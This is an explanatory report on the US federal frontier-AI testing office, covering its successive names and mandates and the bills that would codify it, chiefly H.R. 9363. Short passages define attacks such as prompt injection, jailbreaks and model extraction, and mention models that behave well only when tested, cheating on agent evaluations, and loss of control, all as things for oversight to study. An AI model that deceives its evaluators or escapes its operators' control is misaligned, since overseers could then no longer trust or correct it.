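# Federal bodies for frontier AI safety and security in US bills: their names, mandates and place in the executive branch

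## Which federal office works with frontier AI developers, and why do lawmakers want it in statute?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. The office began as the AI Safety Institute and was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for over a year. This report calls it "the Center" because most of its names include that word.

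The executive branch created the Center, and a president or Commerce secretary can reshape it without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, as of June 2025, Congress had not given any agency broad authority over AI development. Members of both parties have since proposed to write the Center into statute, give it new powers, or hand the testing of frontier models to another department.

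### What the Center does

The Center works with American developers through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in August 2024. Each company's memorandum set the terms on which the Center would receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The parties also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the Center planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

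Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with agreements on 5 May 2026. By then the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing more fully. A developer hands over a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what it can do as well as what it refuses to do. Specialists from other agencies can take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, and the testing can move to classified settings.

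The arrangement lets officials learn what a model can do, and the company may improve its product if it chooses, but the Center has no power to hold up a release. The Commerce Department also decides how to describe the arrangement publicly. In the same month, it took down a section of its website about the new agreements and gave no reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

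The Center can assess a foreign model without an agreement with its developer if the developer has published the weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. It assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and in autumn 2025 it reported on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* covers foreign systems' capabilities and adoption, and any backdoors or other covert behavior.

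The same list includes security guidelines, help for industry in developing voluntary standards, and the defense of American technology against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. The office therefore takes the side of American companies abroad while also testing their products, which is slightly at odds with proposals to make it their supervisor.

### How it was set up, and on what legal footing

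President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. On 1 November, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute through NIST (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The Institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, in particular by evaluating the most advanced models.

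Sources disagree on when the Institute was founded. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gives 2023, while FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives late 2024. FedScoop's date is too late, since the Institute had already signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by August 2024. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which introduced Elizabeth Kelly as first director, uses "will be established" in one sentence and "was established" in another. On 21 May 2024, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* stated that NIST had established the Institute and had since built its leadership team. It is safest to say that Commerce announced the Institute on 1 November 2023 and that it existed by 21 May 2024.

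The Center's legal footing is indirect. The first two statutes listed in NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* assign work to NIST, and neither entry mentions the Center. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks and to support technical standards for trustworthy systems. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 adds research on AI-enabled cybersecurity and testbeds (facilities for trying out systems). Congress has told NIST to do much of the kind of work the Center does, but has let the executive branch decide which office does it.

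The Center stayed open after President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, presumably because NIST's statutory authority never depended on the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Center and gave it new tasks. In the Department of Commerce statement on the change, he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security.

### What an office without a statute lacks

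Lawmakers who want a statute are bothered that the Center survives on those terms. If a secretary can redirect an office by press release, its mandate lasts only as long as the secretary remains interested in it. FedScoop points out that the Center also lacks its own authorization, a provision of law that permits an agency to carry on an activity and, usually, to spend up to a stated amount on it. Without one, no law requires Commerce to have such a center.

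No one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the Center's staff, according to Transformer, and a voluntary agreement binds a company only as far as the company wishes. In June 2026, for example, Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and access to them stopped from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Center seems to have tested the technology only days before the shutdown. Its findings had little influence on the decision, which cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders were fighting over, according to Transformer's account, which rests partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting.

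A statute might not have changed this. The department that houses the Center had legal power over the models and used it. The Center lacked a role in the decision, and a law can only partly give it one.

### The case made in January 2026

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for a statute on 14 January 2026, when the House Science subcommittee he chairs questioned Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Obernolte argued that the Center's model evaluations give the agencies that regulate particular industries a common toolbox, so each doesn't have to invent its own tests. He said this work has a long-term mission and needs continuity, and called it "unhealthy" for every administration to "spin up a brand new agency" to do it. He announced that his forthcoming Great American AI Act would formalize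 the Center.

History only partly supports Obernolte's argument. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed an existing agency rather than building a new one, and Obernolte noted that both versions performed many of the same functions. His argument is stronger about purpose, because an agency that wants to rely on the Center's evaluations has reason to care whether the Center will still be doing them, and for the same ends, after the next election.

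He then asked Kratsios whether Congress should codify the Center, which exists only by executive decision, by establishing it in statute. Kratsios called the Center a very important part of the larger AI agenda and praised its change from a safety institute to one focused on standards and innovation. He said it should concentrate on standards because that is what NIST is good at. MeriTalk reported that he agreed with Obernolte and considered codification important, but in the transcript he did not plainly say yes. At a later House hearing, he told Obernolte that the Center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

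Obernolte and Kratsios were both friendly to the Center, but Obernolte wanted to make model evaluation permanent, while Kratsios repeatedly emphasized standards. A statute has to list the Center's duties, so lawmakers will have to address this difference.

Putting the office in statute would not guarantee it enough staff to do its work. Rep. Haley Stevens of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised this problem, saying the fiscal 2026 budget cut $325 million from NIST and 500 jobs from its laboratory program.

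### What a statute can fix and what it cannot

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill to codify the Center, most directly answers Obernolte's complaint. Under the committee text of 16 June 2026, the Commerce secretary would have 60 days after enactment to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, and three months to appoint its director. The law would then set the Center's name and location and require it to have a director.

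The bill would also put the Center's duties in statute. The director would have to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, evaluate American and foreign frontier systems, help NIST's laboratories with standards, and compare American AI capabilities with those of foreign adversaries. The bill authorizes $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 through 2032, but gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The section expires five years after enactment unless Congress renews it.

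The bill would put the office in statute but deliberately leave part of its scope to the director, who would have 180 days to publish a definition of "covered frontier system". That term determines which models the main testing provisions cover.

The bill would let the director take part in White House discussions of AI policy and communicate directly with the National Security Council, but no one would have to follow the director's advice. Developers could still decline to sign agreements with the Center, the secretary would still choose the director, and a later Congress could amend or repeal the law. Transformer expects the main gain to be stability, which might help the Center recruit. It quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who thinks the Center would do much the same as it does now, "maybe a little bit better". That seems about right for a bill that adds no duties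 on developers, which some lawmakers have sought through other bills.

### How a bill moves through Congress

Several of the proposals are at different stages, which matters when comparing them. Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which is bill text that sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing it. A bill is introduced when a member files it, and it then receives a number that starts with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate. The June text of the AI Security and Innovation Act predates introduction, and the spaces for its number, sponsor and committee are blank.

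The bill then goes to the committee or committees with jurisdiction over its subject. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the 269-page Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Its sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills. At a markup, committee members debate the text, vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The House Science Committee marked up the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June. Both chambers must then pass the same text before it goes to the president.

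The dollar figures in a codifying bill authorize funding but don't provide it. Congress provides the money through a separate appropriation, which can be less than the authorized sum or leave it out. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for the Center over three years, five times the annual figure in the AI Security and Innovation Act.

Bills that have not passed lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and their sponsors must reintroduce them and start over. This has already happened to one effort to codify the Center. A version of the Future of AI Innovation Act cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024, and four senators had to reintroduce it on 26 February 2026, as MeriTalk reported. The current 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In mid-September, none of the bills from the Obernolte and Trahan package had reached the House floor, though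 Obernolte told an industry conference that they could be combined for a vote in December, as Saxena reported. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still reported several competing proposals before Congress.

### The bills

The proposals differ most in what they would require of developers. The Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952, relies mostly on voluntary standards and testing (congress.wiki, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). H.R. 8516 would also put the Center in statute (text on Rep. Ted Lieu's House website).

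The Great American AI Act draft goes further: large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and could face fines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which has five original cosponsors according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, emphasizes the government's power to license private verifiers and revoke their licenses. The News International reports that the government could also halt dangerous deployments, and mentions a separate Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz on catastrophic risk.

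A bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing at the Energy Department, rather than Commerce, a condition of deploying frontier AI, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| Bill | Sponsors | Date | Body | Department | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Hawley, Blumenthal | 2025 | Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program | Energy | Mandatory testing before deployment, with daily fines |
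| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 | Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn | 26 February 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce, in NIST | Mostly voluntary standards and testing |
| H.R. 8516 | Lieu | 119th Congress | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce | Codifies the Center |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Obernolte, Trahan | 4 June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce, outside NIST | Compulsory audits; fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
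| AI Security and Innovation Act, committee text without a number | Obernolte | 16 June 2026 | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Commerce, in NIST | Voluntary testing agreements; no regulatory power |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, with Trahan, Franklin and three others | 23 July 2026 | Federal licensing of independent verification organizations | Commerce, in the June draft that preceded it | Halting dangerous deployments |

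## What has the office been called, and what do the names change?

The Center has had three official names since 2023, and members of Congress have proposed two more. Its duties have changed less often than its name, although each name looks like a short description of the job. A bill's wording also sometimes suggests a different focus from the name it gives the office.

### AI Safety Institute, 2023

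When the Department of Commerce announced the Institute in November 2023, it didn't explain the name beyond saying that the office would work on AI safety and trust. The timing probably explains some of it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom with Vice President Kamala Harris, and she wanted the office to work with similar institutes abroad, including the British AI Safety Institute, whose name the American office took.

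"Safety" covered a lot at first. Commerce wanted standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and "known impacts". Akin Gump's summary of the same day also listed privacy and algorithmic discrimination (automated decisions that disadvantage some groups of people). Six months later the remit included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

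National security was therefore part of the office's work from early on. The TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group that helps the Center test models, also dates from when the office was called the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the group's members as specialists from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Officials had inherited much of the national security focus that they later presented as new.

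### Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025

The office's second name nearly kept the word "safety". On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the administration's plan, citing two unnamed sources. One had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the office kept largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

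Lutnick's stated reason was the complaint about censorship and regulation described earlier. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and in the next sentence that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". In an opinion piece the following day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory and described the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

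A week before the announcement, Lutnick said at an awards ceremony that people want a place to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?", and that the government would not regulate the answer (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Raimondo could have described the office's purpose in the same way. Lutnick seems to have objected less to checking models for safety than to what he thought the previous administration had done in the name of safety.

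Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as another sign that the administration put innovation first, but noted that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

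Later evidence mostly supports the view that the core work continued. Transformer reported in July 2026, citing two sources familiar with the Center, that it was still testing and researching frontier models, as it had since the Biden administration. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety, so the word "safety" was still in a job title a year after it was removed from the office's name.

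The office's tasks did change somewhat. The Commerce Department's list of tasks for the renamed Center omits discrimination, privacy and content authentication. It focuses national security testing on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and adds foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

### Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, 2026

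The third name came from a general order on terminology, Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Under the order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), agencies must now write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law allows. Its stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what scientists had in mind when they coined the older term. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which printed the full text, described the aim as improving the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

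The order doesn't mention the Center. The closest thing to an official reason for the Center's new name is a notice on NIST's website saying that NIST was updating its communications to use the term "as directed" (quoted in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence*). By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was already using the name CAISSI. Whoever chose the name seems to have wanted to keep the old initials and add an S. The Pentagon went further under the same order and renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, though it expects existing programs to continue (ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*).

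The Center's duties barely changed this time. NIST's current description is nearly identical to Lutnick's 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI". One small difference is that the Center now works with "NIST staff", where Lutnick had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The new name also sets no minimum level of capability. The order defines super intelligence the way the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines artificial intelligence, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. That definition would probably include a spam filter. The order gave Kratsios, as the president's science adviser, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a statutory definition and matching amendments to existing laws.

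If Congress enacted a name containing "AI", that would be the office's legal name, because statutes override the order, which covers only non-statutory documents. The office could then have one name in the US Code and another on its website, which complicates the choice of name for anyone drafting a bill.

### The names in the bills

Senate sponsors have followed the executive branch in naming the office. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, S. 4178, used the office's name at the time, AI Safety Institute. The 2026 version, S. 3952, kept the act's title and lead sponsors but uses Center for AI Standards and Innovation. H.R. 8516, the House's American Leadership in AI Act (2026), which Rep. Ted Lieu drafted in April, also uses the newer name.

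The House Science Committee's bills have been more independent in their choice of names. H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024, proposed a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, avoiding "safety" well before Lutnick did. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, now H.R. 9363, proposes a Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill does not explain the choice, but replacing "Standards" with "Security" has the practical advantage of keeping the acronym CAISI. Obernolte and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, kept using the acronym at the markup on 25 June, where members approved the bill unanimously (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

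### Old names left in H.R. 9363

Before that markup, committee staff prepared a substitute, a text that replaces everything in a bill after its opening formula. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, contains three names for what should be one office. The operative clause would establish the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but in the line the substitute would add to the 2020 act's table of contents for the new section, the office appears as the Center for AI *Standards* and Innovation. The section's heading is "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", which matches the title of the 2024 House bill.

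An official's title contains a similar slip. The commerce secretary would have to act through the "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", but the real post is Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology. Laurie Locascio held it in 2023, when she was also director of NIST, and NIST has since used the same title for Craig Burkhardt as acting under secretary and acting director. The drafters may have been thinking of the Center's name.

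All of these leftovers are already in the U.S. House of Representatives draft of 16 June. Its file name, printed at the foot of each page, is "AI_STANDARDS_AND_INNOVATION". Lieu's April bill has the same section number, 5304, and the same line for the table of contents, which is correct in his bill. House drafters seem to have worked from a common template and changed the office's name only in the important places.

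In the six days between the two June texts, the drafters corrected other mistakes but left the wrong names in place. The first draft would have had the Center assess whether "covered frontier systems" were adopting voluntary standards, which is something companies do, not models. The substitute changes the phrase to "covered entities".

### What the mismatch would do in law

If Congress passed the text as it stands, the stray line in the table of contents would change very little. The operative clause creates the office and names it, and a table of contents can't create a second one. In *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1947), the Supreme Court held that a section's heading cannot limit the plain meaning of the text below it, and is useful only for resolving an ambiguity. "To be known as" isn't ambiguous, so the stray line would give no money, duties or powers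 to a Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A lawyer arguing for a broad reading of a vague duty could cite "reliability" in the heading as a sign that Congress cared about more than hostile attacks. The argument would be modest, and the text already includes reliability among the subjects for voluntary standards.

The wrong title for the under secretary is a little more serious because it is in the operative text, which would require that official to publish a definition of the AI systems covered by the main testing provisions. A court would most likely treat the title as a clerical error, since the bill neither creates nor renames a post and only one under secretary runs NIST. But a company unhappy with the definition could still raise the error, and it would be easier for the committee to fix the title before a floor vote.

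### What stayed, what came in and what dropped out

The table compares the tasks that Commerce gave the office with those in the two House bills of 2026. CAISSI has no separate column because its task list is nearly identical to CAISI's.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | H.R. 8516, April 2026 | H.R. 9363 substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The most advanced models | US and foreign systems, partly through voluntary agreements | Capabilities and limitations of AI over time | US and foreign adversary systems, partly through voluntary agreements |
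| Standards | Safety, security, testing, content authentication | Voluntary, mainly on security | Voluntary, on reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | Voluntary, on testing, security and reliability |
| Dangers named | National security, public safety, individual rights | Cyber, biological, chemical; foreign backdoors | Harmful outputs, unforeseen behavior, misuse, adversarial attacks | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear; a list of security threats |
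| Economic security | Not among the announced tasks | Not in the task list | Scenarios to assess | In the purposes and the testing duties |
| Comparison with foreign AI | Not among the announced tasks | Yes | No | Yes |
| The word "safety" | In the name and the tasks | Not in the task list | Throughout | Nowhere |

The office's role has included testing and help with standards under every name. S. 3952 would authorize the Center to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. The bill would also set up an international coalition on standards and research, which is closer to the Safety Institute's network of allies than to Lutnick's instruction to guard against foreign regulation.

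The executive branch's work has covered cyber and weapons risks more consistently than the bills have. These risks are prominent in Lutnick's list and in H.R. 9363. H.R. 8516 would have the Center study misuse and national security risks, but its section on the Center doesn't name any type of weapon.

The foreign comparisons were added in the 2025 renaming, and H.R. 9363 would put them in statute. The other main addition is economic security, which the substitute lists beside national security in the Center's purposes, the testing agreements and the yearly report to Congress, but does not define. The phrase might cover stolen trade secrets, damage to the banking system or the loss of a technological lead to China, so a future director would have some room to decide what it includes.

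Some of the work dropped from the Center's list may return elsewhere in NIST. Roll Call reported that at the June markup the committee also approved a bill on standards for determining the origin of digital content, which is close to the Safety Institute's old task of authenticating AI-generated material. Another bill would have NIST run a voluntary program to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws. Roll Call listed no comparable bill on discrimination or privacy.

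The two House bills share much of their structure, which makes them especially useful for judging whether names reflect mandates. H.R. 8516 would establish the Center to keep the United States ahead in evaluating the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems. The June draft of H.R. 9363 uses almost the same sentence in its long title (the formal description at the top of a bill), but omits all five nouns and refers only to the evaluation of "artificial intelligence systems".

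Two quite different mandates have shared the name "Standards and Innovation." Lutnick's task list never mentions safety, while Lieu's bill mentions it on nearly every page about the Center. "Security and Innovation" better describes what H.R. 9363 contains.

### Does "safety" invite work on bias and speech?

One argument for dropping "safety" from the name is that the word has no clear limit. An office for AI safety might start with bioweapons, move on to biased hiring software and end up telling companies what their chatbots may say. Naming the office for "security" instead would keep its small staff on dangers it can demonstrate and measure. Lutnick's remark about censorship and his emphasis on demonstrable risks both suggest this reasoning.

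The Institute's early record partly supports this. Akin Gump listed algorithmic discrimination among the Institute's tasks in 2023, and the 2024 strategy included individual rights. There is less evidence on speech. The closest of the 2023 tasks is content authentication, which concerns where a picture or text came from, not whether anyone may publish it.

The wording of H.R. 8516 gives the argument less support. Its section on the Center uses "safety" repeatedly but never mentions bias, discrimination, misinformation or speech. The loosest language is in its definition of red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), which includes looking for "harmful outputs" and "undesirable system behaviors". A director could treat a biased or offensive answer as a harmful output. But the bill would stop any government department from regulating a company with information that the company had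 shared with the Center, so the result would be research or advice, not censorship.

Changing the Center's name wouldn't end NIST's work on bias, because the 2020 act already has NIST address fairness and bias in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Both House bills would have the Center avoid unnecessarily duplicating that work, which would keep the Center off the subject more directly than a new name would.

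The word "security" doesn't reliably narrow the office's remit. The substitute would have the Center measure "risks related to artificial intelligence systems, including" national and economic security risks, and "including" leaves room for others. If Congress wants a narrow remit, it would do better to give a complete list of the risks.

### Does "security" leave out accidents and loss of control?

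The opposite worry is that an office for security will look for enemies, such as thieves, spies or terrorists, when many AI failures don't involve any. A system can misunderstand its instructions or do damage while carrying them out. In the worst case, loss of control, it acts against its operators' intentions and they can't stop it.

The headline of the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) uses a name that the office has never had, which suggests that many people still think its job is safety. In the article, Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that may book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way, which a tester who looks only at the final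 booking will miss.

H.R. 9363 would cover some of this. The Center's duty to support standards on reliability and robustness applies to AI systems in general, so it could include Kapoor's travel agent. The Center would also evaluate any "flaw" that results from AI systems, and any system that its director considers relevant. The bill also lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a subject for standards, and this is one of the main lines of research on loss of control.

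The specific duties, however, mostly concern deliberate acts against models rather than accidents. The substitute lists seven threats for the Center's work on security measures, including tampering, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and supply chain attacks. Six involve someone attacking, copying or manipulating a model, and only the seventh, data leakage, can easily happen by accident. H.R. 8516 comes closer to covering accidents. It includes "unforeseen" behavior in what red teaming should find, and would require research on safety risks from the ordinary use of AI as well as its misuse. Neither bill mentions loss of control.

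In practice, the Center has also worked on risks that don't involve attackers. NIST's page for it features a research post titled "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". According to NIST, the Center has also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* under its newest name, so it is working on what can go wrong while developers are still building and testing a model. Staff can evidently do safety work without "safety" in the name, as long as their superiors allow it. If those superiors changed their minds, a statute that omitted safety would give staff little to cite.

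Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He was discussing appointments to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, not H.R. 9363, but the bill is somewhat similar because it provides for classified evaluations and lets the director decide whether to publish any evaluation.

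In the substitute, the word "security" matters most in the definition of covered systems. The draft of 16 June told the Center to define "covered frontier systems" by their capabilities. The substitute replaced these with "covered artificial intelligence systems", which the Center would have to define by characteristics and capabilities "with national or economic security implications". It would have to write that definition with the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, among others. The process for voluntary testing agreements applies only to systems that meet the definition, so it might exclude a model that was dangerous mainly because it was unreliable.

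## What would a testing center with no power to regulate do?

Under the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), the Center could test models and give advice, but it couldn't order a company to do anything. The working version of the bill is the House Science Committee's substitute of 22 June 2026, which members adopted on 25 June with three amendments. Two other bills, S. 3952 in the Senate and H.R. 8516 in the House, would also create a center without regulatory power, though with different jobs.

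### Three activities and a catch-all

The substitute gives the Center three broad tasks. The Center would measure risks from AI systems, including risks to national and economic security. It would help federal agencies and outside organizations exchange information to reduce those risks. It would also support work that keeps the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation.

A longer list of the director's duties follows, ending with any other action the director considers necessary for the three activities. This catch-all gives the director a lot of freedom over what to study. For example, no duty mentions models that behave well only when they detect a test, but the director could study them as part of measuring risk.

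The third activity could conflict with the first. A published finding that an American model is dangerous might help a Chinese competitor, and the bill has no rule for which activity takes priority.

### Security measures and the seven threats

The director's first duty is to evaluate and improve the security measures on covered systems, and to try to reduce their misuse. The substitute lists seven threats for this work but doesn't define them. In ordinary technical use they mean roughly the following:

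- **Model serialization attacks:** someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when a user loads the file.
- **Model tampering:** someone alters a model, for instance by changing its weights, so that it behaves differently.
- **Data leakage:** a system reveals private information, such as personal details from its training data.
- **Adversarial prompt injection:** an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email.
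- **Model extraction:** someone copies a model, for example by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers.
- **Model jailbreaks:** a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards.
- **Supply chain attacks:** an attacker corrupts something the developer gets from elsewhere, such as a software library or a dataset.

The Center could not "improve" a company's defenses alone. It could find weaknesses, suggest repairs and publish better methods, but the company would have to make the changes.

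### Testing by agreement

The director would also have to set up a process for voluntary agreements, under which the Center would run classified or unclassified evaluations. These would cover risks to national and economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Five companies have already signed agreements with the Center, so the main change would be that a future director couldn't stop offering them.

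Any "covered entity" could sign unless it is located in a foreign adversary, which the bill defines through a list in defense law (China, Iran, North Korea and Russia). A covered entity is an organization or group of organizations with a "demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate" a covered system. British and French developers could therefore sign, as could an independent testing group that has never built a model. A start-up training its first large model might not qualify because it has not yet demonstrated that ability.

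The bill leaves the terms of an agreement to negotiation. It doesn't specify how long before release a company should hand over a model, whether testers should get a version without safeguards, or whether they should see the final version. These details largely determine how much the testers can find.

### Testing without an agreement

Even without agreements, the director would also have to evaluate covered systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, along with any security vulnerability, flaw or "malign foreign activity" that results from AI systems.

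But the bill gives the Center no right of access to carry out this duty. If an American developer refused to cooperate, the Center could test only what an ordinary customer can use, usually a finished product with its safeguards on. It would learn less from this than from its current agreements. The only exception is models with published weights, which the Center could test without the developer's cooperation.

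The list of countries leaves out America's allies, so the director would have no specific duty to evaluate a French model. But another clause covers any AI system the director considers relevant.

The director would also compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries, using capability milestones that the director chooses. That choice could affect the result. For example, if the United States were well ahead on writing software but behind on controlling robots, a director who left out robots would report a large lead.

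### Standards, and what the committee added

NIST's laboratories would develop the voluntary standards with the Center's support, on subjects including the testing of covered systems, data center security, and security mechanisms built into hardware. The director would then assess whether companies were adopting the standards and what was stopping them. This is the closest the bill comes to supervision, but companies would face no penalty for ignoring the standards.

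Members added three subjects by voice vote at the 25 June markup, according to the House Science Committee's record. Rep. Bill Foster's amendment covers standards for AI agents, and Rep. Valerie Foushee's covers research on explaining how models reach their outputs. Rep. George Whitesides' amendment would have the Center assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

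All three sponsors are Democrats, and their additions move the bill slightly away from its focus on attackers. Whitesides' addition is probably the most important, because people worry about losing control of AI that improves AI. Foushee also offered an amendment on child safety assessments but withdrew it.

### Who decides which models count

The under secretary who runs NIST, acting through the Center's director, would have 180 days after enactment to publish a definition of "covered artificial intelligence systems". The under secretary would coordinate with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The director could bring in other agencies and update the definition later.

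This choice determines much of the Center's scope. The duty to improve security measures, the voluntary agreements and the evaluations of American and adversary models all concern covered systems. The bill also defines a "covered entity" as an organization that can develop or evaluate a covered system, and it protects the confidentiality of information only if that information comes from a covered entity.

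If the definition were narrow and included only models that give serious help with biological or nuclear weapons, a company whose model was good at hacking but poor at biology would fall outside the Center's testing agreements. If the company shared information anyway, it would do so without the bill's protections. If the definition were very broad, a small staff would have far too much to test. Because "economic security" has no definition either, the covered systems might include a bank's fraud detection software.

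Even under a narrow definition, the Center could still study flaws that result from any AI system, evaluate whatever the director considered relevant, and support general standards on security and reliability.

Other bills set numerical thresholds instead. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company can check those figures in its own accounts, but it can't be sure what a model is capable of until someone tests it. The Center might therefore have to test a model to find out whether the model is covered. The substitute partly provides for this with a research program, in consultation with developers, to measure what AI systems can and can't do over time.

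The Center would have to exist within 60 days, but the officials would have 180 days to define covered systems. For up to four months, the Center could therefore have duties toward covered systems before any systems were covered. If the officials missed their deadline, no default definition would take effect.

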